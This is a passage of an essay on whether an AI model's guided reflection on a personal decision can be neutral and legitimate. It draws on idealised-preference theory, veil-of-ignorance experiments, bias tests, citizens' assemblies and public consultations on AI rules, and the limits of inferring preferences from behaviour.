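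Velleman (1988) raises a more basic objection in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. The same fact can be represented in different ways, which can arouse different desires. Ines could think of the distance to the post as nine thousand kilometres, as a fourteen-hour journey, or as an empty chair at her mother's table on Sundays. All three could be accurate, and none contains an evaluative word. Asking for the most vivid one doesn't help much, because a person can picture the journey as vividly as the chair. Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured one such effect by describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

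A designer can't answer Velleman by showing Ines every representation, because there is no complete list and the designer would still have to decide how long to spend on each. The best reply uses Sobel's idea that the purpose of information is to give a person an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. Some representations serve that purpose better than others. Ines learns almost nothing from a figure in kilometres about what it is like to live far from a sick parent, so the assistant has a reason to go beyond the figure without having decided that she should stay. The purpose also limits how much she has to learn. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis asked only for completely accurate powers of imagination, assuming that a person doesn't need every truth to grasp what a life would be like.

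This reply removes the crudest choices but leaves subtler ones. Four years abroad include homesick evenings and mornings when a rare orchid flowers, and an evening's conversation has to leave out nearly all of them. Two equally faithful summaries could still incline a person toward different conclusions.

### Comparing lives from one standpoint

Even a perfect description of each life might not be enough to compare them. Sobel (1994) argued that some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. As Shemmer (2011) puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, a person comparing two ways of experiencing the same event would have to occupy both points of view at once, which is impossible if those points of view conflict.

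The most promising way round this is to have the person live each life in turn, forgetting each one before beginning the next. Ines would spend four years abroad, forget them, and then spend four years caring for her mother. At the end, both sets of memories would return and she would choose. Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out Sobel's reasons for doubting that this works. Suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it, and once Ines remembers both lives, she has an outlook she had in neither. She might be baffled by the small satisfactions she felt as a carer, although they were real at the time.

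The idealised Ines's outlook would also keep changing. She might give different advice in March than in June, and picking one date seems arbitrary. Sobel also worried that an adviser with such vast experience might look down on ordinary life, much as a person's former self might judge their life after brain damage, and conclude that the real Ines was better off dead.

Every available judge has a history, which is a problem for a designer who wants neutrality. Ines would judge as a botanist after the years abroad and as a carer after the years at home. With a parliament of simulated selves, no one has to live both lives. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that no member could then compare her own life with all the others, so each might overrate or underrate parts of her own.

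The first of two good replies is to require less of the person reflecting. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) holds that a person's welfare depends on the preferences she can form from accurate information and considered judgment, rather than on what she would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. How much information that takes may vary with the person and the choice. Ines could spend a fortnight at a field station and a fortnight looking after her mother full-time, which would correct her worst mistakes about both lives without making her a different woman. But somebody still has to decide how much information is enough, and a fortnight might show the post at its most exciting and the care at its most exhausting.

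The other reply accepts that some comparisons have no answer. If some well-informed versions of Ines would recommend taking the post and others would recommend providing the care, perhaps neither life is better for her and they aren't equally good either. Similarly, a theory of baldness is no worse because it leaves some heads unclassified. On this view, the lack of a neutral judge matters little, provided the assistant tells Ines that the lives can't be ranked and doesn't let its template produce a ranking.

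Shemmer describes a person whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but don't require. The informed self now wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no reason to do so. Shemmer proposes that an idealised self should give only advice whose justification could be clear to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. Such an assistant could apply this when reporting its findings by separating the changes that the facts required in a simulated Ines from those that merely happened to her. Shemmer doubts that even this version captures what people ordinarily mean by well-being, but it seems sound as a rule for advisers.

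### The adviser's method

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines an adviser instructed to favour no values. He concedes that nobody can do philosophy without a method, so the adviser must already have commitments about how to reason. It also has to choose its words, and the instruction to be neutral leaves many choices open.

Suppose Ines says that she would feel guilty if she left, but would never blame a friend for leaving. An adviser that values consistency would point out that she holds herself to a stricter standard and ask her to drop one of the two judgments. Another would treat the difference as a sign that she owes her own mother something that no general rule can express. Both could speak gently and without evaluative language, but the first would probably make it easier for her to leave.

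The adviser could explain both methods and let Ines choose, but it would still have to decide which methods to mention and how to describe them to someone who had never thought about the question. Gloor concludes that if small differences like these lead a person to very different values, her idealised values are under-defined, meaning that no single correct answer exists even given all the facts about her.

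### Choosing behind a veil

Some procedures are easier to defend because they openly change people's answers. Rawls proposed that people choose their society's principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried this with principles for an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. They ran five studies with a total of 2,508 participants, whose payments depended on what they chose.

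Participants belonged to a group that harvested trees, in which some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. They chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It would either raise the total harvest by working mainly in the dense fields or help the members who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the rest were behind the veil and did not know.

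People behind the veil more often chose to help the worst off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this, and they mentioned fairness unprompted more often. In a later round, participants knew how the assistant would affect them and had a selfish reason to change their minds. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice.

The veil of ignorance moved people towards one of the two principles, so its effects are not neutral. Orchestras that audition players behind a screen may also hire different people as a result, but few would call the screen biased for that reason. The veil and the screen both hide something that most people can agree in advance should not decide the outcome, and both treat everyone's position alike. The choices people make when they know their own advantage are hardly a neutral baseline either.

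The later endorsement adds only a little to this defence. People like to appear consistent, so some who had said that fairness mattered to them may have been reluctant to go back on it. The researchers also offered only two principles. Patten quotes an older complaint about Rawls's version, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that it presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, in which the best anyone can wish for is to pursue their own path unimpeded. Someone who thinks a good life consists in belonging to a family may not accept that she should choose as though she didn't know which family was hers.

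A veil could help Ines with part of her problem. The assistant might ask what rule she would want for families with a sick parent if she didn't know whether she would be the botanist, the brother or the mother. She might notice that she would never choose a rule under which daughters do all the nursing. But a veil that hid her love of botany and her affection for her mother would hide the things she was trying to weigh. A veil is better suited to deciding how people should share a burden than to working out what one of them cares about.

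### Testing for neutrality

AI developers have had to deal with neutrality mainly in politics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no system can be completely neutral, because judgments of neutrality are subjective and bias enters through training data, algorithms and how people use the system. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for approximating it.

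One practical test of neutrality is to make the same request from opposing viewpoints and compare the responses. *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a test, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. A model passes if it helps both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, but the same model also did the grading, so the score depends partly on its own standard of equal help. The test also counted refusals separately, which matters because a model that refused every request would treat both sides the same.

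For Ines's assistant, researchers could write pairs of users with the same story and the same degree of doubt, one leaning towards the post and one towards the care. Suppose the assistant questions the leaning of 70 out of 200 who want to stay and 40 out of 200 who want to go. The rates are 35% and 20%, and the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.044

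The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An engineer might still defend the gap by saying that people who plan to stay often forget about paid care and so need more questions. He may be right, because the two options are not symmetrical, but he should publish his reason and stop describing the treatment as equal.

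Swapping the sides tests how the assistant behaves. To measure how it affects users, a company would have to assign them at random to versions that vary whether the post or the care comes first and whether the text says "taking up the post" or "leaving your mother". Detecting small effects requires large groups. If about half of users decide to stay, each version would need roughly 1,570 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A popular assistant would have that many users in a day, but few outside researchers could afford to recruit them.

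The company could also measure drift by asking users which way they lean before the first evening and after the last. If 500 of 1,000 users lean towards staying both times, the average drift is zero, but 200 people might have switched in each direction. Some would have switched anyway, so the company needs a comparison group that answers the question twice without using the assistant. It should report the number of switches in both groups as well as the average drift.

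If the drift isn't zero, somebody has to judge whether the assistant informed people or pushed them. A second comparison group could read a plain leaflet with the same facts. If the leaflet moved people as far as the assistant did, the facts would be the more likely cause, although the leaflet's wording could also have influenced them. Patten's definition of neutral effects also relies on a suitable baseline, and no experiment can determine which baseline is suitable.

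Even good results on all these tests would cover only the options and wordings that somebody thought to try. An assistant could be fair between the post and the care but never mention the job at the botanical garden an hour away. It could also press every user, whichever way she leaned, to treat the decision as hers alone. That would pass the swap test but discourage anyone who believes that families should decide such things together.

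An assistant also shouldn't pass the swap test on every pair of options. If a user leans towards emptying her mother's savings account, the assistant shouldn't argue as hard for the theft as it would for leaving the money alone. Patten similarly holds that the state need not be neutral towards ways of life that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Nearly everyone would accept the theft as an exception. But some of Ines's relatives might count leaving a sick mother as one too, and the company would need a way to decide whether they were right.

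## Can public deliberation settle how individuals should reflect?

The company could let citizens decide which reflection procedures an assistant may offer and which one starts if the user picks none. Admissible procedures are the ones people accept as fair enough for their results to count. An engineer's preference for alphabetical order would then matter less, and a recruitment agency couldn't pay to have a procedure included.

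### Citizens who designed a voting system

Citizens have occasionally designed a procedure that everyone then had to consider living under. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, the candidate with the most votes won each electoral district, and in 2001 the opposition won 42% of the vote but only two of the 79 seats. The government asked a group of randomly chosen citizens, the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, whether to keep this system. The assembly's report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), describes how they decided.

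Organisers sent 23,034 letters to people on the voters list. About 7% replied that they were interested, and 964 came to selection meetings, where organisers drew the names of one man and one woman for each district from a hat. The organisers then noticed that they had drawn no Aboriginal members, and the government let them add two. Including the chair, the assembly had 161 members.

They spent six weekends learning about voting systems from political scientists, with small-group discussions after each lecture. In May and June 2004 they held fifty public hearings, which about 3,000 people attended, and they received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn they settled on three values (proportional results, local representation and choice for voters) and built two detailed systems to compare. These were the single transferable vote, in which people rank the candidates in a district with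 several seats, and a mixed-member proportional system.

The members preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31. They rejected the existing system by 142 to 11 and recommended the new one by 146 to 7. They had also considered order effects, and proposed that each ballot paper list the parties and candidates in random order so that nobody gained from being at the top.

The government had said it would act only if 60% of voters approved the proposal and it won majorities in 60% of districts. In the referendum of May 2005, the proposal won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. In a second referendum, in 2009, it won 39.1%.

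The assembly is good evidence that ordinary people can learn a technical subject and design a workable procedure. But the government wrote the question, limiting the assembly to how ballots become seats and requiring any new system to fit the Canadian constitution and the Westminster model of parliament. Members heard many complaints about how parties choose their candidates but couldn't make recommendations on the subject. The recommendations of an assembly on AI would depend just as much on the question it was given. If the question were "Which procedures should an assistant offer?", members couldn't recommend that an assistant stay out of decisions like Ines's altogether.

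### What AI companies have asked the public

Malkin and Alnemr examine projects based on deliberative democracy and commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, an early experiment on AI behaviour, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on principles from the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a forum about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf.

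| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 American adults | Proposed short rules for a chatbot and voted on them | A research model trained on the public's rules |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Some changes to the Model Spec |
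| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Stanford's lab and six technology companies | 503 people in the United States and India | Read briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups | A set of public priorities for the companies |

The first exercise gave participants the most freedom. They submitted 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and voted on one another's. The researchers still made many decisions. They screened out people who had never come across generative AI, supplied 21 statements to start the process, and reduced the total to 275. Most of the discarded statements were duplicates, nonsense or offensive, but some were requests for things that training on a list of principles couldn't achieve, such as reporting illegal activity. The researchers then kept the 95 most widely supported ideas, because Anthropic's own list of principles contained 95. Anthropic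 (2023) published the result as 75 principles.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and was about as good at language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Much of the difficulty in a reflection procedure comes from such conflicts. For example, an assistant told to be supportive and to be honest about weak plans would have to choose between the two when Ines described her plan.

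OpenAI kept more control over its process. It selected the prompts, and its internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, defer or set aside. When participants judged replies to the prompts, they agreed on average about 80% of the time with a reasoning model that OpenAI had told to rank the same replies by the Model Spec. This gives the Model Spec only limited support, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences and might have agreed with people for that reason. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not see the final proposals, weigh principles against one another or have much time to deliberate.

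The forum on agents gave people that time, but its organisers described its subject as "complex questions the AI industry is considering", which kept the agenda close to the companies' own questions.

*Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and became more open to using them for medical and financial tasks if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to fit their culture, but to ask about it rather than infer it from their language or location. Neither account names a product that a company changed as a result. The Stanford lab has announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

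None of the findings these organisers highlight concerns how an assistant should guide someone's reflection. The closest are the preference for asking over inferring and, in Huang's experiment, the public's wish for balanced information. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group which topic should come first, whether relatives should join in, or when the assistant should stop.

Companies are writing standards that depend on the answers. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may accept reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. The document lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors, and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic has also consulted philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders, and hopes the conversations might inform the constitution. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's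 rules around five values, including human agency. According to the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version has the model check with a user who might not endorse a request on reflection. Consulting people about such a standard is worthwhile, but the company still decides what counts as reflection.

### Three decisions before anyone votes

Even if a company put reflection procedures to the public, it might still have to make ethical judgments itself. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers can't avoid ethical judgment by building an AI to follow society's views, because somebody must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

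Each exercise required these decisions. Huang's team left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI left out people who couldn't read English. On a question like Ines's, it would matter whether the sample included people too ill to fill in a survey, since they are the ones who need the care. The exercises also measured people's views differently, from a few dozen quick votes in Huang's experiment to eleven months of work in British Columbia.

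The method of combining views can determine the result even when nobody disputes the votes. Huang's team sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement. This protects a group from a larger one that outvotes it. In an invented vote on two possible defaults, 70% of participants belong to the larger group:

| Proposed default | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall | Product |
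|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user reflects alone | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |
| A relative joins in | 70% | 75% | 71.5% | 0.53 |

A simple vote count favours the proposal to reflect alone, while multiplying the two groups' approval rates favours the proposal to involve a relative. In Huang's experiment, the lowest-scoring idea to make the list scored about 0.72, so neither proposal would have been included. A method that keeps only what both groups accept will give little guidance on the questions that divide them, and the company would continue to decide those itself.

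An assembly is itself a form of guided reflection, which raises a further problem of measurement. In British Columbia, somebody chose the lecturers, the textbook and the order of the weekends. If the order of topics can change what Ines wants, it might also change which procedures an assembly approves. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared people who had discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law with control groups. This kind of comparison can show that deliberation changed people's views, but not whether a different briefing would have changed them in another direction. Organisers could test this by running several assemblies with different briefings, and then look for the limits that all of them approved.

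Public input still has value if Baum is right. Someone has to make the initial decisions, but a legislature has a better claim to make them than a company does. People can also correct those decisions in public, as British Columbia did when it added Aboriginal members.

### Why should anyone else defer to an assembly?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting small assemblies decide for everyone. A random sample can represent the public when it is drawn because its members think much as the public does, but the learning phase is meant to change their minds. By the end, they may hold views that most people don't share, for reasons most people have never considered, and everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. Lafont would rather use assemblies to provoke wider public debate or to challenge existing policy.

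The votes in British Columbia fit her description. About 95% of the assembly members who voted recommended the new system, which won 58% of the public vote a few months later. The gap doesn't show which side was right, and the assembly never claimed the power to decide.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends a larger role for assemblies. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that a lottery gives every citizen an equal chance of exercising power, which elections don't. Her *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. A defender can add that people already accept the verdicts of juries whose discussions they never heard. Lafont can reply that a jury decides one case under laws the public can change, and that voters can remove a legislator but not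 someone chosen by lottery.

Her objection seems right about binding decisions on matters that divide the public. It is a weaker reason to keep the present arrangement, in which Ines defers to a company whose discussions she didn't hear either and whose managers she can't vote out. An assembly could publish its reasons and put its proposals to a legislature. The company would then have good reason to follow the assembly's rules, but Ines is being asked to accept something more personal than a rule.

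### From public rules to personal values

A majority can legitimately restrict what a company does to its users, just as a city may close a rat-infested kitchen without every diner's consent. One template can influence a million people, few of whom could inspect it, and their decisions affect relatives who never used the assistant. If the public bans exercises that a recruitment agency has secretly paid for, Ines has no strong complaint, even if she would have enjoyed them.

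Suppose an assembly votes 70 to 30 that assistants should begin guided reflection with family obligations. In the toy model, Ines then decides to stay with her mother. The vote explains why the company used that order and may oblige the company to keep using it. But it gives Ines no new reason to want to stay, because the voters knew nothing about her and were deciding only how assistants should behave.

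In Estlund's account, a voter who loses may still think the law is mistaken. A law can't settle what someone thinks, but a public vote would have to do that to make the result of reflection Ines's own. People also have less need for a single answer about how to reflect. British Columbia could use only one system at a time to elect its legislature, whereas Ines can reflect alone while her neighbour reflects with four sisters and a priest.

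The vote might still indirectly help Ines pass Christman's test. She would probably feel less tricked if she learned that her fellow citizens, rather than a sponsor, had chosen the order. Public control would also reduce the company's power over her, which matters on Oshana's account, though a majority can dominate people too.

Some people treat a community's decision as their own. A nun who has taken vows may accept her convent's rule about when to pray as part of who she is, even on days when she would have voted against it. But the rule is hers because she has identified with the convent. A dissenter who merely lives in the same country as the majority hasn't done anything similar.

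### Limits set by the public, choices made by the person

A more modest proposal is for the public to set limits on what assistants may do, and for each person to choose a procedure within those limits. An assembly might forbid false prognoses and hidden sponsors, and require that users can leave without losing their notes. These rules would protect people who reflect in very different ways. The public, rather than the designer, would also decide which influences belong on Dworkin's list of forbidden ones.

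*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) offers a detailed plan with a similar structure. A council of 100 people, chosen at random for two-year terms, would take a three-month course on AI and then select three constitutions for AI models. It would choose from documents written by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. So the drafters would keep much of their control over the options, and the company, not the user, would pick from the final three.

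The final choice about how to reflect could be left to the user. Someone would still have to decide what happens when she doesn't choose. Defaults can have large effects, so if the public left that decision to the company, it would give back some of the control it had taken. The public could instead require users to choose, or set the default itself.

The limits pose the greatest risk to minorities. Suppose a religious community thinks that a hard decision should begin with an elder's advice. Most members of an assembly might see this as giving up one's judgment, and forbid assistants to offer any procedure that includes it. People in the community could still visit their elders in person and reflect as they wished, but they wouldn't have an assistant that suited them, as the majority would. An assembly could reduce this risk by making procedures easy to add and hard to ban, and by reserving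 bans for procedures that deceive people or stop them from leaving.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that even the process in Huang's experiment involved a kind of majority rule. The product of the two groups' votes does protect a large minority, but only one that the sorting method detects. The smaller group contained about 35% of the people sorted. If everyone else agreed with a statement, it could reach the cut-off of 0.723 with 27.7% of that group opposed:

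0.35 × 0.277 ≈ 0.097

A principle could therefore govern the model even if almost one participant in ten rejected it. Collecting signatures wouldn't help small groups much either, because a community of 60,000 adults would need at least 40,000 outsiders to sign to reach Frazier's threshold of 100,000.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, suggest marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement. An assistant could then tell Ines that citizens disagree about whether relatives should take part, and ask what she prefers. Their simulations suggest that the process for maintaining such a constitution could withstand bad actors making up half of the citizens, as long as 75% of the deliberating body meant well. This result concerns sabotage, but a minority can also lose to people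 who mean well.

Protecting a community's procedure could in turn trap some of its members in it. A young woman whose family expects her to follow the elders' advice may want to hear from someone else first. If the public guarantees every user the right to switch procedures, it protects her but overrides the elders. They may see that right as the majority's way of life presented as a safeguard.

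## If every procedure embeds contestable values, does procedural legitimacy fail?

The elders could make the same complaint about every safeguard a company might adopt. Letting Ines choose her own procedure puts the individual before the family. A company that publishes the template assumes people should know what influences them, and one that gives her a right to leave assumes her present doubts deserve protection. If every procedure contains values that a sensible person could reject, then the authority Ines's result is supposed to get from how she reached it seems to depend on those values and on whoever put them there.

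### Fair votes and Sunday worship

In 1980 the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely proposed that American courts should protect the democratic process, including voting and political speech, and leave most choices about values to the people's representatives. Laurence Tribe replied in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that such theories also depend on controversial value judgments. For example, burglars lose every vote on burglary, and a court that says the process has treated them fairly needs a view about burglary as well as voting.

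The philosopher Joshua Cohen makes a related argument against Stuart Hampshire in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994). Hampshire thought that people with different moral views could agree on fair procedures even though they would never agree on which results were just. He thought they could reasonably demand a hearing, but that it was fanatical to insist on winning.

Cohen imagines a country where everyone accepts democratic procedures and has full political rights. It then passes a constitutional amendment requiring everyone to worship on Sundays. The minority who believe they have a religious duty to worship on another day can still vote, stand for office and campaign for repeal, so the amendment leaves the procedure intact. But they could hardly have agreed to a procedure that might realistically lead to such an amendment. The country could make the procedure more acceptable to them by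 requiring more than a simple majority for laws on religion. But if the country calls the new procedure fairer because it protects worship better, it is judging the procedure by a value that isn't procedural.

An assistant that gives equal consideration to taking the post and caring for parents has the same difficulty. A woman who believes that God commands her to look after her parents doesn't regard the question as open, and for her, even spending an evening discussing the post's attractions concedes too much. The company could let users exempt their religious duties from discussion, but it would then have to decide whether a family tradition or a promise to a dying father deserved the same exemption.

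*A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) argues that social contract theories of justice, such as those of Hobbes and Rawls, are either purely procedural but not just, or just but only derivatively procedural. In guided reflection, the engineer's coin toss between templates comes close to the first, since it favours neither answer but gives Ines no reason to accept the one she gets. A procedure that earns her trust by respecting her judgment is closer to the second, because its authority comes from the value of doing so.

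### Beyond full information

Defenders of idealised preferences might hope to avoid these disputes by improving only what a person knows, since full information seems the least partisan improvement. On this view, once Ines knew every fact, what she preferred would be up to her.

Rosati's worry applies here, since a fully informed adviser may be too different from the person she advises. A more serious problem is that knowing all the facts doesn't resolve Ines's conflict. If she can't work out from partial knowledge how much her ambition should count against her duty, she can't work it out from complete knowledge either, unless one of the facts is about what matters.

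Accounts of idealisation therefore usually add requirements such as vivid imagination, calm, consistency or freedom from bias, and each needs a defence. Calm may help Ines think, but an hour of anger might help her see how little her family has asked of her brother. In most subjects a bias is a tendency to miss the truth. If there is no independent truth about what she should value, calling her devotion to her mother a bias just means that it should count for less. Brandt tried to admit only facts, but Velleman objected that someone still has to choose how to represent them.

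Suppose a woman who left a sick parent writes a truthful, well-reasoned memoir that persuades most of its readers that nobody owes their parents anything. Ines hears about this effect before she reads the book. She may regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing, although afterwards she would say it had freed her. Somebody has to decide whether her ideal reflection includes reading it. Her later gratitude won't settle the question, since many incompatible procedures lead the people who go through them to approve of them afterwards.

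A designer could try a more neutral rule, such as excluding any influence that would have worked whatever its message. That would rule out hypnosis but not the memoir, which works because of its content. It might also rule out her love of the valley where she grew up, since she would probably have loved another valley just as much if her parents had lived there. Few people would want a procedure to remove attachments like that.

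### One set of choices, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a machine can't work out from Ines's choices alone what she wants and which choices were mistakes. So studying her choices isn't enough for a machine to help her avoid mistakes without importing someone else's values.

They describe a person by a goal and a planner. The goal scores each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns that goal into choices, including all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the choices and has to work out both the goal and the planner from them.

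In an invented example, Ines visits her mother every weekend except when the orchids are in flower, when she goes to the fields to look for plants. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

| Explanation | Ordinary weekend: visit / fields | Orchid weekend: visit / fields | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with one goal | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher score |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lower score |
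| No goal | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows the rule "visit, unless the orchids are out" |

On the first explanation, a helpful assistant would buy her a train ticket to her mother's on ordinary weekends. On the second, it would send her there only when the orchids were in flower, and try to keep her away otherwise. On the third, nothing it did could help or harm her.

More observation wouldn't reveal which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the explanations still predict the same behavior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, notes that when two theories always make the same predictions, either can be used for predicting. But the choice matters for an adviser, because it would give opposite advice depending on which goal it believed the person had.

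Hedging helps only a little. If scores can run from −1 to +1, an adviser that sends Ines one way might lose her 2 points by choosing an option worth −1 over one worth +1. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that no strategy can do better in general, because some possible goal always makes the adviser's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

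### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and Occam's razor is the rule that they should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can fully describe it. By that measure, the anti-rational Ines is hardly more complicated than the rational one, though she looks more contrived.

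Call the planner *p* and the goal *R*, so that *p*(*R*) is the set of choices the planner makes when given that goal. Now define a contrary planner, −*p*, which treats every goal as though it were the opposite one:

(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

If the contrary planner is given the opposite goal, the two reversals cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

The choices are the same under both explanations. A program that describes the first explanation needs only a few extra symbols to describe the second, however complicated Ines is. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants something or its opposite.

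The result also applies to the other rows of the table. Every explanation has to generate her choices, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of those choices. Each of the three explanations in the table is only slightly longer than that description, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

A believable account of Ines would probably be longer, because it has to state which of her choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of one shopper would have to give the size of this error for every kind of purchase. Nobody could infer those sizes from her choices without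 already assuming something about what she wanted.

### The limits of the theorem

The result depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single symbol and all its rivals were enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which simple operations such as reversing a goal take short programs. Defining "reasonable" is an old and unsolved problem.

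They also prove only that the strange explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable language. They conjecture that the believable explanation is more complex, and support this mostly with qualitative arguments. They point out that a precise definition of "believable" would come close to solving the original problem.

The theorem also covers only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. When she calls his bet, she may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that he has an even better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see which calculation she had made, provided the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean. For a human, someone would have to establish what her brain activity represented.

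This doesn't make the choice between explanations arbitrary. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

The difficulty also arises in guided reflection, even though Ines can speak for herself. Suppose she leaned towards the post on the first evening and towards her mother on the last. The assistant may have corrected a mistake about what she wanted, or changed what she wanted. Her own account would help, but she too has to decide which of her earlier feelings were errors, and the conversations may have influenced that judgment. A designer who says the procedure "removes errors" has already assumed which changes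 count as corrections.

### Are all values equally contested?

A value can be contestable without many people contesting it. None of Ines's relatives would take seriously the idea that she visits her mother because she hates to and always does what she least wants. Someone could object to a rule against inventing a prognosis, but a company could defend that rule far more easily than a rule that family always comes first. Public agreement doesn't prove that a value is correct, but legitimacy among people who disagree mainly requires a procedure they can accept, and some procedures are much easier to accept than others.

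This reply refutes the claim that all procedures are equally arbitrary, but it helps less with the choices that divide people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ines's relatives may agree that she doesn't secretly hate her mother, but disagree about whether her guilt is a distortion to set aside or a sign of what she owes.

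Hampshire's view suggests a different reply, that people who disagree about how to live may still share some thin procedural values, such as giving everyone a hearing. Cohen denies that these values are easier to agree on than values about results. He claims only that if people with different moral views can agree on fair procedures, they can also agree on some substantive values, such as freedom of conscience. He acknowledges that a nihilist could accept this parity and conclude that people can agree on neither. The embedded-values objection needs the nihilist's conclusion, and showing that procedures contain values doesn't establish it.

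Cohen also argues that accepting a procedure can commit people to more than they expected. If nearly all adults have access to a democratic process, nobody who accepts the process can consistently argue within it that one group's interests count for less. Similarly, a company that invites daughters and sons to reflect as equals has a reason to reject a template that treats a daughter's career as less important than a son's. The company can then openly defend equality as the basis of its procedure. Elders who never accepted that starting point won't be persuaded, so the company can claim wide support but not universal consent.

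### Judging procedures by their reliability

A realist, who believes there are truths about what Ines should value, can answer the objection more directly. On this view, as with Enoch's watch, the procedure only needs to be accurate, whatever values its designer holds.

It is hard to find out whether a reflection procedure is reliable. Doctors can check a thermometer against boiling water, but nobody has a list of correct answers about careers and sick parents to check a procedure against. A designer could borrow methods that work where answers are known, such as physicists' preference for simple theories. But the success of simple theories in physics is weak evidence that a simple account of Ines's obligations is likely to be right.

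Path dependence can at least reveal some unreliability without anyone knowing the answers. Suppose a company puts the post first for half of its users, chosen at random, and that 20 in every 100 users would stay or go depending on the order. If one answer is right for each of these people, whichever it is, about half of them will get the wrong one:

20 × ½ = 10 wrong answers in every hundred

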